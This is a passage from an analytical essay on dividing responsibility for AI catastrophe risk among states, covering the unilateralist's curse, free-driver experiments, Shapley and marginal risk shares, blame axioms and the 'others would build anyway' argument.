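The same arithmetic applies, with the sign reversed, when a project needs everyone's consent. Suppose a treaty worth +1 to the world takes effect only if five states all ratify it, and they make errors like those above. Each state has a 15.9% chance of wrongly rejecting the treaty, so it fails 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as a real example, though they note that many vetoes reflect national interests and not just different views of the common good.

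A treaty that let states publish dangerous models only by unanimous consent would therefore replace a bias toward publishing with a bias against it. That might be a good exchange for decisions that nobody can reverse. Unanimity would be a bad rule for changing the treaty itself, because one pessimistic member could keep an outdated safety standard in force.

### How well the model fits states that build AI

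Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society has already learned to manage the problem in many areas. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. International negotiations can have a similar effect by making governments compare their estimates. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with too little regulation and for new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Data on extreme risks is also scarce, so actors use different models and reach very different conclusions. This makes their errors large, which is when the curse is strongest.

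Few states could act today, though more will be able to as capabilities spread. The number in the formula may also need to exceed the number of states. Until the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. Similarly, a government that decides against a release still has to stop every company and employee who could make one.

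States also differ in how well they judge. Errors of judgement alone could produce the own risks in the three-state example. Suppose a mistaken launch causes a catastrophe, and all three states are considering a project worth −1. Their own risks are 10%, 6% and 4% if their errors have standard deviations of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.57. The total is 18.8%, as in the independent case. If A learned to evaluate the project as well as C does, its own risk would fall to 4% and the total to 13.4%, without a cut in its activity. Better tests may therefore be a less burdensome way to reduce risk than limits on computing power, as long as the danger really does come from mistakes.

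That condition often fails, because a state can profit from a project that harms the world. If each of five states would gain an extra 0.5 for itself by launching the project worth −1, each would launch whenever its error was above 0.5. The chance that at least one launches would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%. Correcting the errors would prevent these launches, since the project is a loss even for the state that launches it. If the private gain were greater than 1, a state would launch even with perfect information, so better evaluation would not prevent the launch.

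In the model, states also decide without seeing what the others do. Real states would watch each other, and one that saw four rivals decline to publish a similar AI system would have good reason to reconsider. It could also conclude that its rivals were hiding something, or hurry because it feared losing a race. The formula is more useful for a one-off decision, such as whether to allow a release, than for a long development programme in which states keep reacting to each other.

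### The free driver

When states want different things, the most extreme preference can decide the outcome, just as the most optimistic estimate does. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies this for solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to free-ride on the others' cuts. Geoengineering might cost only about eight billion dollars a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay, so the danger is that one country does too much.

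Weitzman calls such a thing a "gob", short for good or bad, because more of it helps some countries and hurts others. If country i prefers the level xᵢ, and nobody can reverse what another country does, the outcome is

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The country that wants the most geoengineering is the free driver, and everyone else gets more than they want. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this problem doesn't go away when countries share information, because nobody has made a mistake. Weitzman proposes requiring a large majority, such as three quarters of the votes, for any increase. He admits the proposal is almost surely naive. His model also simplifies heavily, since it assumes that geoengineering is free and that every country has the same penalty for each unit above its preferred level.

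The capability of the most powerful AI system that anyone builds is something like a "gob", which can be a public good or a public bad. A state that badly wants military or economic advantage might accept more risk than its neighbours would, and expose them to it too. The comparison with geoengineering is weaker on cost, since frontier AI needs huge data centres, but it fits the publication of model weights well because publishing a finished model costs almost nothing.

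### Testing the free driver in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction with students at the University of Bologna. There were six sessions of 24 students, who played in teams of two. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In each round, a team received 150 tokens and chose how many units to produce, from 0 to 15. If g is a team's own production, G is the production of its whole group and G* is the group total that the team was assigned to prefer, its earnings were

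150 − 4 × |g| − 10 × |G − G*|

The preferred totals were 2, 6 and 10. Teams first played in pairs and then, for 15 rounds, in groups of six, with two teams for each preferred total. A team that wanted a higher total had a reason to produce more by itself, because each unit cost it 4 tokens but earned it 10 by bringing the total closer to the one it preferred. Combined earnings were highest, at 716 tokens, when the total was 6. In theory, the total would be 10, with combined earnings of 620 tokens, or 87% of the maximum.

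The groups of six produced 9.8 units on average and earned 82% of the maximum. The teams that preferred 10 produced 86% of the units and earned about 65% more than those that preferred 2.

In half of the sessions, teams could also choose negative amounts to cancel out what others had produced. The average total was then almost exactly 6, but earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, half of what theory predicted. Some of the loss came from teams spending tokens to undo each other's work, but more came from unpredictability, since groups hit exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds and often ended far above or below it. For AI, the closest parallel would be states sabotaging each other's data centres, which could cause large losses even if it kept development at a sensible level on average.

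Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the test with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. They used groups of three, changed the members after every round and allowed no communication. The average total was 10.01, again close to 10 and well above the optimum of 6. It fell to 9.15 when players had unequal resources, and to 9.48 when only the largest individual contribution counted, as in a best-shot good. The free drivers were less extreme than in Bologna and did 64% of the production, because players who wanted less still produced some.

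Two experiments with similar results make the basic prediction fairly credible for games of this kind. But these games differ greatly from decisions about AI, because the players knew everyone's preferences and exactly what each choice would do, and a bad round did not affect the next one. Governments might be more restrained if they feared retaliation, or less restrained if their leaders had much more to gain than the students, who had only a few euros at stake.

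One possible remedy is to pay the free driver to hold back. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues allowed such payments in a similar game. In theory the payments should have restored efficiency, but they had only a modest effect, especially in the larger groups. Paying a single state may also be useless if another state wants the same outcome. In the Bologna game, if one of the two teams that preferred 10 had stopped producing, the other would have had a strong incentive to produce all ten units itself.

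## Computing each state's share: marginal, average and Shapley methods

If two states would each publish the same dangerous model, stopping only one of them does not reduce the risk, even though together they cause all of it. The three main methods for assigning each state a share of the risk are marginal, average and Shapley. Marginal and Shapley shares are equal whenever the risk function is additive, and average shares match them if risk is also proportional to activity. Otherwise the methods can give very different shares.

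### Three procedures

All three methods start from the total risk. Let R(A, B, C) be the risk when all three states in the example have AI programmes, and R(B, C) the risk if A had none.

To find A's marginal contribution, an analyst estimates the risk with every state active, estimates it again without A, and subtracts:

R(A, B, C) − R(B, C)

The analyst also has to specify what B and C would do if A stopped. In the three-team race with μ = e = 1, the total risk is 66.7%. If one team leaves and the other two respond by taking more care, the risk falls to 50%, so the marginal contribution of the team that left is 16.7 percentage points. If the other two carried on as before, the risk would stay at 66.7% and the marginal contribution would be zero.

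A's average contribution is its fraction of all activity multiplied by the total risk. A does 50 of the 100 units of activity, so it is assigned half of the total risk under any risk function. This method needs the least information, but the result depends on how activity is measured. If inspectors counted published models instead of computing power, and C had published most of them, C would have the largest share.

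The Shapley method, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, imagines the states starting their programmes one at a time:

1. List every order in which the states could start.
2. For each order, record how much the total risk rises when each state joins.
3. Average each state's figures over all the orders.

Under the worst-performer function, for example, the total is the highest own risk among the active states. If C starts first, it adds its own 4 points. If B joins next, the highest own risk rises from 4% to 6%, so B adds 2 points, and A then adds the last 4. Three states can start in six different orders:

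| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 6.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

In these averages, the three states split the first 4 points of risk equally, because any one of their programmes would create them. Only A and B could create the next 2 points, so they get 1 each, and A alone gets the last 4.

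Averaging over every order in which the states could have started prevents a state's share from depending on when it actually started. Suppose that A started first, then B, then C, and that the danger appears at 60 units of combined activity. B's programme takes the total from 50 to 80 units. If only the actual order counted, B would get all 10 points and A none, although A's programme is larger and the risk could not exist without it.

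### The three-state example by each method

This table gives the shares of A, B and C, in that order, in percentage points:

| Risk function | Total | Marginal | Average | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 10, 6, 4 | 10, 6, 4 | 10, 6, 4 |
| Independent risks | 18.8 | 9.0, 5.2, 3.4 | 9.4, 5.6, 3.8 | 9.5, 5.6, 3.7 |
| Worst performer | 10 | 4, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 2 | 6.33, 2.33, 1.33 |
| Threshold at 60 units | 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 2 | 6.67, 1.67, 1.67 |
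| Threshold at 45 units | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 2 | 6.67, 1.67, 1.67 |
| Leader-determined | 7.6 | 2.4, −0.7, −0.9 | 3.8, 2.3, 1.5 | 5.3, 1.7, 0.6 |

For independent risks of this size, the three methods differ by less than half a point for every state. Negotiators who expected such risks could choose the simplest method with little effect on any state's share. With a threshold, A's share can be none, half or all of the risk, depending on the method and where the threshold lies.

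The two thresholds give the same Shapley shares. A alone, or B and C together, can end the risk at 60 units by stopping and create it at 45 units by starting. Removing the states one by one at 60 units therefore matches adding them in the same order at 45 units, and the Shapley method averages over every order.

In the leader-determined case, B and C have negative marginal contributions because either might reach a dangerous capability before A, which is more reckless. Their Shapley shares are still positive because each adds all of its own risk in the orderings where it comes first. A Shapley share can also be negative. If C's own risk were zero and its activity still 20 units, its share would be about −1.4 points.

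### Why marginal contributions don't sum to the total

The marginal method treats every state as if it were the last to join. If later states add less risk than earlier ones, because their programmes would fail in some of the same futures, the marginal contributions sum to less than the total. Under the worst-performer function, they sum to 4 points out of 10. At a threshold of 45 units, they sum to zero because any two states can create the risk without the third.

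If later states add more than earlier ones, the sum is too large. Suppose the threshold were 90 units. No two states could reach it, so the risk would vanish if any one of them stopped. Each state's marginal contribution would be 10 points, and together they would account for 30 points of a 10-point risk. The Shapley shares would be 3.33 points each. (At 60 units, the marginal contributions happen to sum to exactly 10, but this is a coincidence.)

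Both errors occur in the race model, where the marginal contributions sum to twice the total with two teams and to only 50 of the 66.7 points with three. The first team adds no risk, the second adds 50 points and the third adds 16.7. The Shapley method counts each team in each position equally often:

(0 + 50 + 16.7) / 3 = 22.2 points

Three of these shares add up to the full 66.7%. The marginal method's shortfall grows as more teams join. With n teams (n ≥ 2), the total risk is 1 − 1/n and the marginal contributions sum to 1/(n − 1). Eleven teams would create a risk of 91%, but their marginal contributions would sum to only 10 percentage points.

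### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Listing orders takes too long when there are many states, since ten states have more than 3.6 million. The formula groups together all the orders in which the same states come before state i. If S is a group of states without i, |S| is the number of states in it, and n is the number of states in total, the share of state i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(S and i) − R(S) ]

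where Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty group. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the states in S come before i, and the second is the risk that i adds when it joins them. For A, this gives

⅓ × R(A) + ⅙ × [R(A, B) − R(B)] + ⅙ × [R(A, C) − R(C)] + ⅓ × [R(A, B, C) − R(B, C)]

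Under the worst-performer function, that is 10/3 + 4/6 + 6/6 + 4/3 = 6.33, as in the table of orders.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, list four axioms, or basic requirements, that Shapley shares satisfy:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total risk.
- Symmetry: two states that would add the same risk to every group get the same share.
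- Null player: a state that would add no risk to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two separate risks, a state's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

Only the Shapley method satisfies all four axioms for every risk function. The marginal method fails efficiency. The average method fails symmetry when the threshold is 60 units. B and C are then interchangeable, because each can create the risk only with A's help, but B gets 3 points and C gets 2. If the threshold were 75 units, the average method would also fail the null player axiom. A and B could reach the threshold together, but adding C to a group would never change whether the group reached it. The average method would still give C 2 points, while C's Shapley share would be zero.

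Linearity is useful because different hazards can follow different risk functions. Suppose accidents follow the sum in the table, misuse follows the worst-performer function, and the two never cause a catastrophe in the same future. An analyst can then divide each hazard's risk among the states separately and add each state's shares, which gives A 10 + 6.33 = 16.33 points.

Another set of axioms leads to the same method. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, keep efficiency and symmetry but replace the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a state adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. They credit Young (1985) with proving that only Shapley shares meet all three requirements.

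Strong monotonicity matters for incentives because it guarantees that a state's share will not rise if the state lowers the risk it adds to every group. It also keeps other states' recklessness from raising a state's share when their risks are separate. Suppose that, in the additive case, B's own risk rose from 6% to 16% while every state's activity and A's own risk stayed the same. The total would rise to 30%. A's average contribution would rise from 10 points to 15, and B's would be only 9. A's Shapley share would stay at 10 points, and B's would be 16.

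### What each method is good for

Marginal contributions predict what will happen if one state changes course. If the threshold is 45 units and A agrees to stop, the total risk will not fall at all, although A's Shapley share is two thirds of it. A negotiator who promised a fall of 6.67 points would be wrong. To predict the effect of several states stopping, the analyst has to remove them all at once and not add up their separate contributions. At the same threshold, A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, but the risk disappears if both stop. (Whether a zero marginal contribution excuses a state is a different question.)

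Average contributions suit simple accounting because inspectors can check computing power without agreeing on how any programme might fail, and a state can calculate its own share from published totals. The method works well when the risk function is close to a sum and activity is about equally dangerous everywhere, but badly when one state is far more careless than the rest.

Shapley shares are meant for dividing a total. Suppose the parties want to raise $100 million for an inspectorate in proportion to the risk each of them causes, and they accept the worst-performer function. A would pay $63.3 million, B $23.3 million and C $13.3 million under Shapley shares, whereas A would pay the full amount under the marginal method. At a threshold of 45 units, the marginal method can't divide the cost at all, because every state's marginal contribution is zero.

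Treaty negotiators could therefore divide the inspectorate's costs by Shapley shares and still use marginal contributions to decide which state's restraint to seek first.

### Objections to Shapley shares

One objection to the Shapley method is that it requires estimates of the risk from groups of states that never existed. Three states form seven groups with at least one member, ten form 1,023 and twenty form more than a million. We get evidence about only one group at a time, the states that currently have programmes.

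The amount of calculation is not the main difficulty with Shapley shares, because they can be estimated from random samples. Tang and colleagues used the shares to find which actions had led to extreme events, such as market crashes, in simulations populated by AI agents. One test had four agents acting over five time steps, which makes 20 actions and about a million groups of actions. Estimates from 1,000 samples usually had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact shares, where 1 means that the two sets are in exactly the same proportions.

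But nobody can rerun the history of AI with some of the actions changed, as Tang and colleagues could with their simulations. It is hard even to say what C's programme would look like if A had never had one, and the answer affects the shares. Suppose that the risks add up to 20% as before, but C could build nothing dangerous without A's published research. C's 4 points then depend on both states, so A and C split them equally, and the Shapley shares become 12, 6 and 2.

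Defenders can reply that the marginal method also relies on an imaginary world, one without A, though that world is closer to our own. If states affect one another only in pairs, an analyst studying ten states would also need only 55 estimates (ten own risks and 45 pairwise effects) instead of 1,023. Tang and colleagues handled missing actions by replacing an agent's action with one that experts had marked as safe, rather than deleting it. A treaty could similarly define a state's absence as a programme that meets the agreed safety standard, which is easier to imagine than a world in which that state had never done any AI research.

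Another problem is that Shapley shares can change when states split or merge, even if nobody changes how much AI they develop. With the threshold of 60 units, suppose A divides into two states with 25 units each. Any three of the four states can then reach the threshold and no two can, so each has a Shapley share of 2.5 points. The two halves of A together have 5 points, down from 6.67. If B and C merged instead, their combined share would rise from 3.33 points to 5.

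Splitting a state can also increase its share. Under the worst-performer function, if A split into two states, each as reckless as A, their combined share would be 7.33 points, up from A's 6.33. The average method avoids this because the two states' computing power would still total 50 units.

Countries rarely split up to reduce their treaty obligations, but a state could move half its data centres to an ally and describe them as the ally's programme. The treaty would need a rule against this, such as counting programmes under common control as one. The marginal method is even more sensitive to a split. In the threshold example, if A split in two, its marginal contribution would fall from 10 points to zero for each half. Arguably, the shares should change if the new states really decide separately, because two governments can make different mistakes and respond differently to pressure.

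The most basic objection is that the axioms are about fairness, not causation. When a risk exists only because several programmes interact, there may be no fact about how much of it each one caused. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility may be impossible to divide among its members, just as a stew can be delicious because of how its ingredients combine, without each ingredient supplying a definite fraction of the flavour. Friedenberg and Halpern, who discuss this comparison, think Cooper would reject the efficiency axiom in such cases.

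This objection is right about what the method can establish, because the risk function contains all the causal information and the Shapley formula only divides the result. Two analysts who agree about what would happen in every group could still disagree about the shares if one rejected a Shapley axiom. But a treaty still needs some rule for dividing costs, such as those of an inspectorate. Courts face the same problem when several people's actions combine to cause damage. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a 2016 study by Ferey and Dehez, which applied Shapley shares to accident cases where the damage each person does depends on what others did earlier. The results seemed reasonable and fitted some earlier court decisions.

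Courts do not always divide damages this way. Under joint and several liability, the injured party can recover the full amount from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of it from the others. An AI treaty could do the same for compensation, using Shapley shares only to divide the cost among the responsible states.

### Dividing a group's blame

By a state's share of the risk, negotiators may also mean its share of the blame, which researchers have tried to define precisely. Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman overfishes because he expects at least ten others to do so, which means his own choice hardly matters. Each has almost no blame when judged individually, even though the group is clearly to blame.

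Their solution is to measure the blame of the whole group first. Let d be the reduction in the probability of the bad outcome that the group could have achieved by coordinating, and k the extra cost of doing so. A number N, larger than any of the costs, sets how much weight cost receives. The group's blame is then

d × (N − k) / N

for whichever way of coordinating gives the highest result. If three states could have reduced the risk by 20 points at a cost of a quarter of N, their collective blame would be 15 points. If the fishermen had no common language and could hardly coordinate, k would be close to N and their blame close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame by the Shapley method. Fishermen in identical positions would each get a hundredth of it.

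In their definition, a group never has less blame than a smaller group within it, because it has all of the smaller group's options, so nobody's share is negative. The leader-determined risk function lacks this property because adding a careful state can lower the total, which is why a perfectly safe C had a negative share.

Friedenberg and Halpern also show how much blame can depend on beliefs. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a good bill because five members vote against it. Given one member's beliefs about the others, the group's blame is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. A second member has the same beliefs but would have given up only a quarter as much by changing her vote, so her share is 0.120. A third believes that the members were less able to persuade one another. Given her beliefs, the group's blame falls to 0.317, but her share is 0.079, slightly higher than the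 first member's, because her vote matters more if persuasion is weak. States could likewise argue about whose estimates to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either a member's own beliefs or those that society thinks a reasonable person should have.

### Responsibility before and after the event

A state's responsibility can also depend on whether it is assessed before or after the outcome. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A group has forward responsibility if its members could guarantee in advance that the bad outcome would not happen. It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point as events unfolded, its members knew enough to guarantee this. It has causal backward responsibility if its members could have prevented the outcome by acting differently, given what everyone else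 actually did, whether or not they could have known this. In each case only the smallest such groups count, and the Shapley method divides responsibility among individuals.

In one of their examples, guard 1 can load a gun that could kill a prisoner. Guard 2 can fire it without knowing whether it is loaded, and guard 3 can fire it knowing everything that has happened. Guard 3 and at least one other guard must cooperate to guarantee that the prisoner lives. Guard 3 therefore has two thirds of the forward responsibility, and the others have a sixth each. A, B and C have the same shares at a threshold of 45 units, where A and at least one other state must stop to remove the risk.

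Now suppose that guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does nothing and guard 3 shoots. Guard 3 has all of the strategic backward responsibility because guard 3 knew that the gun was loaded. If guard 3 would not have fired unless one of the others had acted first, guards 1 and 3 each have half of the causal responsibility.

In another example, ten marksmen know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but not which one. Before they fire, each has a tenth of the responsibility. Afterward, whoever had the bullet has all the causal responsibility. Something similar could happen if ten states released AI models and one turned out to be dangerous. A treaty that sets duties in advance needs shares based on what is known beforehand, while a court awarding compensation might prefer causal shares.

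Baier and colleagues call their approach descriptive and avoid the word "blameworthiness". They warn against comparing their values across models or kinds of responsibility, so a share of two thirds is meaningful only within one model. Delegates who disagreed about whether the guards' story or the marksmen's better models AI development could not settle it by comparing the shares.

### Why no measure satisfies every requirement

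Other researchers work in the opposite direction, combining individual contributions into a figure for the group. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) compares four ways to do this: the sum, the mean, the maximum, and the formula for independent risks, which subtracts the product of every (1 − rᵢ) from 1, where rᵢ is an individual contribution. The sum can exceed 100%, the mean falls when someone who contributed nothing joins the group, and the maximum counts only the largest contribution. The product formula avoids these problems. If an operator twice ignores a warning that a machine is 90% likely to break down, the first decision contributes 0.9 and the second adds 0.9 of the remaining 0.1, for a total of 0.99.

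Hiller and colleagues prove that only this formula meets all four of their requirements. The result must be linear in each contribution, it must not depend on who made which contribution or when, a contribution of zero must change nothing, and a contribution of 1 must make the group fully responsible. But the proof doesn't show that the risks from AI programmes are independent. Showing that would require evidence about how programmes fail. The linearity requirement rules out using the maximum contribution, yet the maximum could be the right description of the actual risk if programmes share weaknesses.

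They also prove that three reasonable requirements for individual contributions conflict: someone who takes the only safe action should have no responsibility, someone who takes the only harmful action should have full responsibility, and the same action should count equally in situations that the person can't tell apart. For example, two self-driving vehicles approaching each other avoid a crash only if both move to their right or both to their left. The second vehicle moves right without knowing what the first has done. This was the only safe action if the first also moved right, and the only harmful one if the first moved left. The first two requirements therefore give the second vehicle no responsibility in one case and full responsibility in the other, but the third requires its responsibility to be the same in both. States that choose safety measures without knowing what their rivals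 are doing can be in the same position.

Heitzig and Hiller, who used the example of two people shooting a third to object to additive measures, had earlier tested four measures of their own against a longer list of requirements. The four measures are how much a group raises the guaranteed probability of a bad outcome, how much it raises the worst-case probability, how much risk it takes, and how much risk it takes beyond the unavoidable minimum. No measure met all the requirements, though each requirement was met by at least one measure.

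They applied the measures to elections with one morally unacceptable option. When there are only two options, someone who votes for the unacceptable one is fully responsible by both measures based on risk-taking, since any vote might have been decisive, and not responsible at all by the other two measures. With three or more options and a large electorate, a single voter is fully responsible however they vote if all risk counts, because a different vote might have helped another option to win. If only avoidable risk counts, that voter is never responsible.

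All four measures also meet the requirement that a group's responsibility stay the same when two of its members merge into one. Shapley shares fail it, since B and C's combined share rose from 3.33 points to 5 when they merged. Heitzig and Hiller point out that, together with a related requirement, it also rules out dividing responsibility equally among members or using power indices, which measure each voter's influence across many possible groups. Negotiators who want shares that always sum to the total and treat interchangeable states alike would have to give up the merger requirement and write rules about which programmes count as one state.

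## Testing the claim that a state adds no risk because others would build anyway

The replaceability argument is that a state's development adds no risk because another state would do the same. A government could use it to reject its share of the risk, however that share is calculated. The 45-unit threshold seems to support the argument, since no state there could remove the risk by stopping. But "others would build it anyway" can mean three different things. If others would build the same thing at once, the state's work has no effect on the risk. If they would build it later, the state's work brings the danger forward. If they would build it less carefully, the state's work makes the world safer.

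### What each version has to prove

To show that its programme adds no risk, a state needs evidence that stopping would cause a rival to expand. A rival's existing programme runs alongside the state's, and if their risks are independent, the state's programme still adds nearly all of its own risk. A rival replaces the state's programme when it hires the researchers or buys the chips that the state gives up, and the replacement is usually partial. If A closes its programme in the additive example and its rivals take up 40 of its 50 units with the same care, activity falls by 10 units. A's programme had therefore been adding 2 percentage points of risk, less than the 10 points attributed to it. The claim of no added risk is most plausible for a state whose developers publish a model when anyone can already download an equally dangerous one.

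If others would build the same system later, the state has to show how much later and what the world would do with the extra time. Developers are months apart, and even lags this short can affect the risk. Suppose a capability carries a 2% risk of catastrophe for each year it exists, and a treaty counts risk over ten years. If A's developers reach it after four years, the risk is 11.4%. If A had no programme and B reached it after five, the risk would be 9.6%. A's programme therefore adds 1.8 percentage points, and more if people would have used the extra year to develop vaccines or repair software. Delay can also do harm, for example if chips become so cheap in the meantime that many developers reach the capability together.

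The claim that others would be less careful needs the most evidence. The state has to show who would take its place, how dangerous their systems would be, and that these builders would not become more careful once it stopped building. It also has to show that building first lets a careful state protect everyone.

### When the most careful state leaves

Suppose states A, B and C are racing to a dangerous capability, and only the first to reach it matters. Their chances of being first are 70%, 25% and 5%. A is the most careful, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it gets there first, compared with 20% for B and 50% for C. These figures replace the own risks used so far. If A leaves the race, B and C split its 70% chance in proportion to their own chances.

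| | A first | B first | C first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 70% × 10% | 25% × 20% | 5% × 50% | 14.5% |
| A leaves, B and C stay as careless | | 83.3% × 20% | 16.7% × 50% | 25% |
| A leaves, B and C take more care | | 83.3% × 8% | 16.7% × 20% | 10% |

A is right that the world is safer with its programme only if B and C don't change; otherwise, A is wrong by 4.5 points.

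A short formula shows which states can make the claim at all. Let p be a state's chance of being first, r the risk if it is first, and R′ the total risk without it. If the other states' risks stay fixed, the total with the state in the race is pr + (1 − p)R′, so leaving changes the total by

R′ − [pr + (1 − p)R′] = p × (R′ − r)

For A, that is 0.7 × (25% − 10%), a rise of 10.5 points. For B, it is 0.25 × (12.7% − 20%), a fall of 1.8 points, and for C it is a fall of 1.9 points. A state can claim to reduce the risk only if it is safer than the race that would continue without it.

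Even A can make this claim only if the race effect is small enough. The total risk is 14.5% with A and 25% without A if nobody relaxes, so A's exit lowers the risk if it cuts the danger from both B and C by more than 42%. (In the last row of the table, the cut is 60%.) Nobody has measured how much states would relax, but some evidence suggests that they would. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A's exit would remove the rival that B and C are chasing, but they would still be chasing each other, and participants in an experiment may relax more easily than governments.

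The number of competitors may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with showing that when more developers share an industry's fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. If that holds for states, A's exit would help as long as B and C did not absorb A's researchers and chips.

The argument also leaves open how fast A should go. A could stay in the race but use some of its lead to test for longer. Suppose this halves its risk from 10% to 5% but lowers its chance of being first from 70% to 60%. The total risk falls from 14.5% to 13%, even though B and C are now more likely to win. The extra testing reduces the total as long as A's chance of being first stays above 52.5%. A government that defends its programme as the careful one therefore still has to justify any hurry by its developers.

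The answer also depends on whether we imagine A leaving the race now or never having begun. A may have published the research that B and C are using, or frightened them into starting. In that case, the world might be safer today with A in the race than if A left now, and safer still if A had never begun. A negotiator setting duties for the next decade should compare A's leaving now with A's staying, while a court deciding who created the danger would have to go back to before A began.

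Each state would also want to use its own risk estimates. Suppose B believes that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if B builds first and 30% if A does. By these estimates, the total risk is 26% with B in the race and 31.3% without it, so B concludes that its participation makes the world safer, just as A concludes about its own. A treaty could allow the argument only if someone other than the state making it estimated the risks.

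### Whether anyone answers for a harm that all produced

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined if it would still have happened had any one of the people who caused it not acted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers a version of the two-shooters case in which either bullet alone would have been fatal. The victim died because of what the shooters did together, though neither made a difference individually. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act by itself harms nobody. He defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

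At the 45-unit threshold, Parfit's rule applies to A. The smallest groups that could remove the risk by stopping are A with B and A with C, and A is in both. Whether the rule applies to B or C is less clear, because each can argue that the other is A's partner. The rule works best when there is only one smallest group.

Shelly Kagan gave a different answer, based on expected effects, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 customers have each bought one. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25, so a customer who doesn't know the count should expect each purchase to cause one chicken's death on average. On this view, a state can't excuse its programme by saying it made no difference, unless it knew that beforehand. If the threshold is equally likely to be 45 or 60 units, A's stopping is equally likely to remove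 all of the 10-point risk or none of it, so A should count its programme as adding 5 points.

Kagan thought all such cases would turn out to contain a trigger. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that some may not, because there may be no single act that turns a slight change into a harm. She later argued that an act can help prevent an outcome without making the difference to it, provided that the outcome is not already settled and might come about partly because too few people acted that way. Her account suits accumulative risk, where nobody could name the fraudulent message or false news story that made a society ungovernable. Kagan's is more useful for a release of model weights or a loss of control, which are definite events whose probability states can at least argue about.

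Heitzig and Hiller call it "dodging" when someone uses a calculation to escape responsibility that intuitively belongs to them. For example, they hold a person fully responsible for throwing a stone at a window without knowing whether somebody else has already thrown one, because the stone might have made the difference. They also refuse to let beliefs about what others will probably do lower anyone's responsibility, because other people have free will. This strict rule would be bad for forecasting, since an analyst mostly needs to know what rivals are likely to do. It is more attractive as a rule about blame. If A, B and C each prove that the 10-point risk would exist without them, and this excuses them under a treaty, no state has to do anything about a danger that the three of them created.

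These replies are much weaker against a state that says its rivals are more careless. In the example above, A's exit raises the risk to 25% if nobody relaxes, and belonging to a harmful group doesn't change that. A can therefore reasonably decline to stop alone. But the risk falls to zero if all three stop, so A has a strong reason to offer to stop if B and C do. A state that uses the argument and refuses such an offer probably has other motives for staying in the race.

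### What courts have made of the argument

The law has dealt with similar excuses. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, and Bosnia claimed that Serbia should have prevented it. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (ICJ, 2007), the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent the genocide. The court said this duty requires states to use "all means reasonably available to them", but doesn't require them to succeed. It held that a state can't escape responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because the "combined efforts of several States" might have achieved what one state could not.

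But Serbia did not have to pay compensation for this breach. Bosnia would have had to show with enough certainty that the genocide "would in fact have been averted" if Serbia had done its duty. Law Times reports that the court considered reparations inappropriate because nothing showed that the genocide had resulted from Serbia's failure. The court therefore treated the claim that a state made no difference as irrelevant to whether it broke its duty but decisive for whether it owes compensation. A treaty on AI could separate breach from compensation in the same way. The judgment isn't a direct precedent, since the court applied a specific treaty to a state with close ties to the killers, and no treaty yet obliges states to prevent an AI catastrophe.

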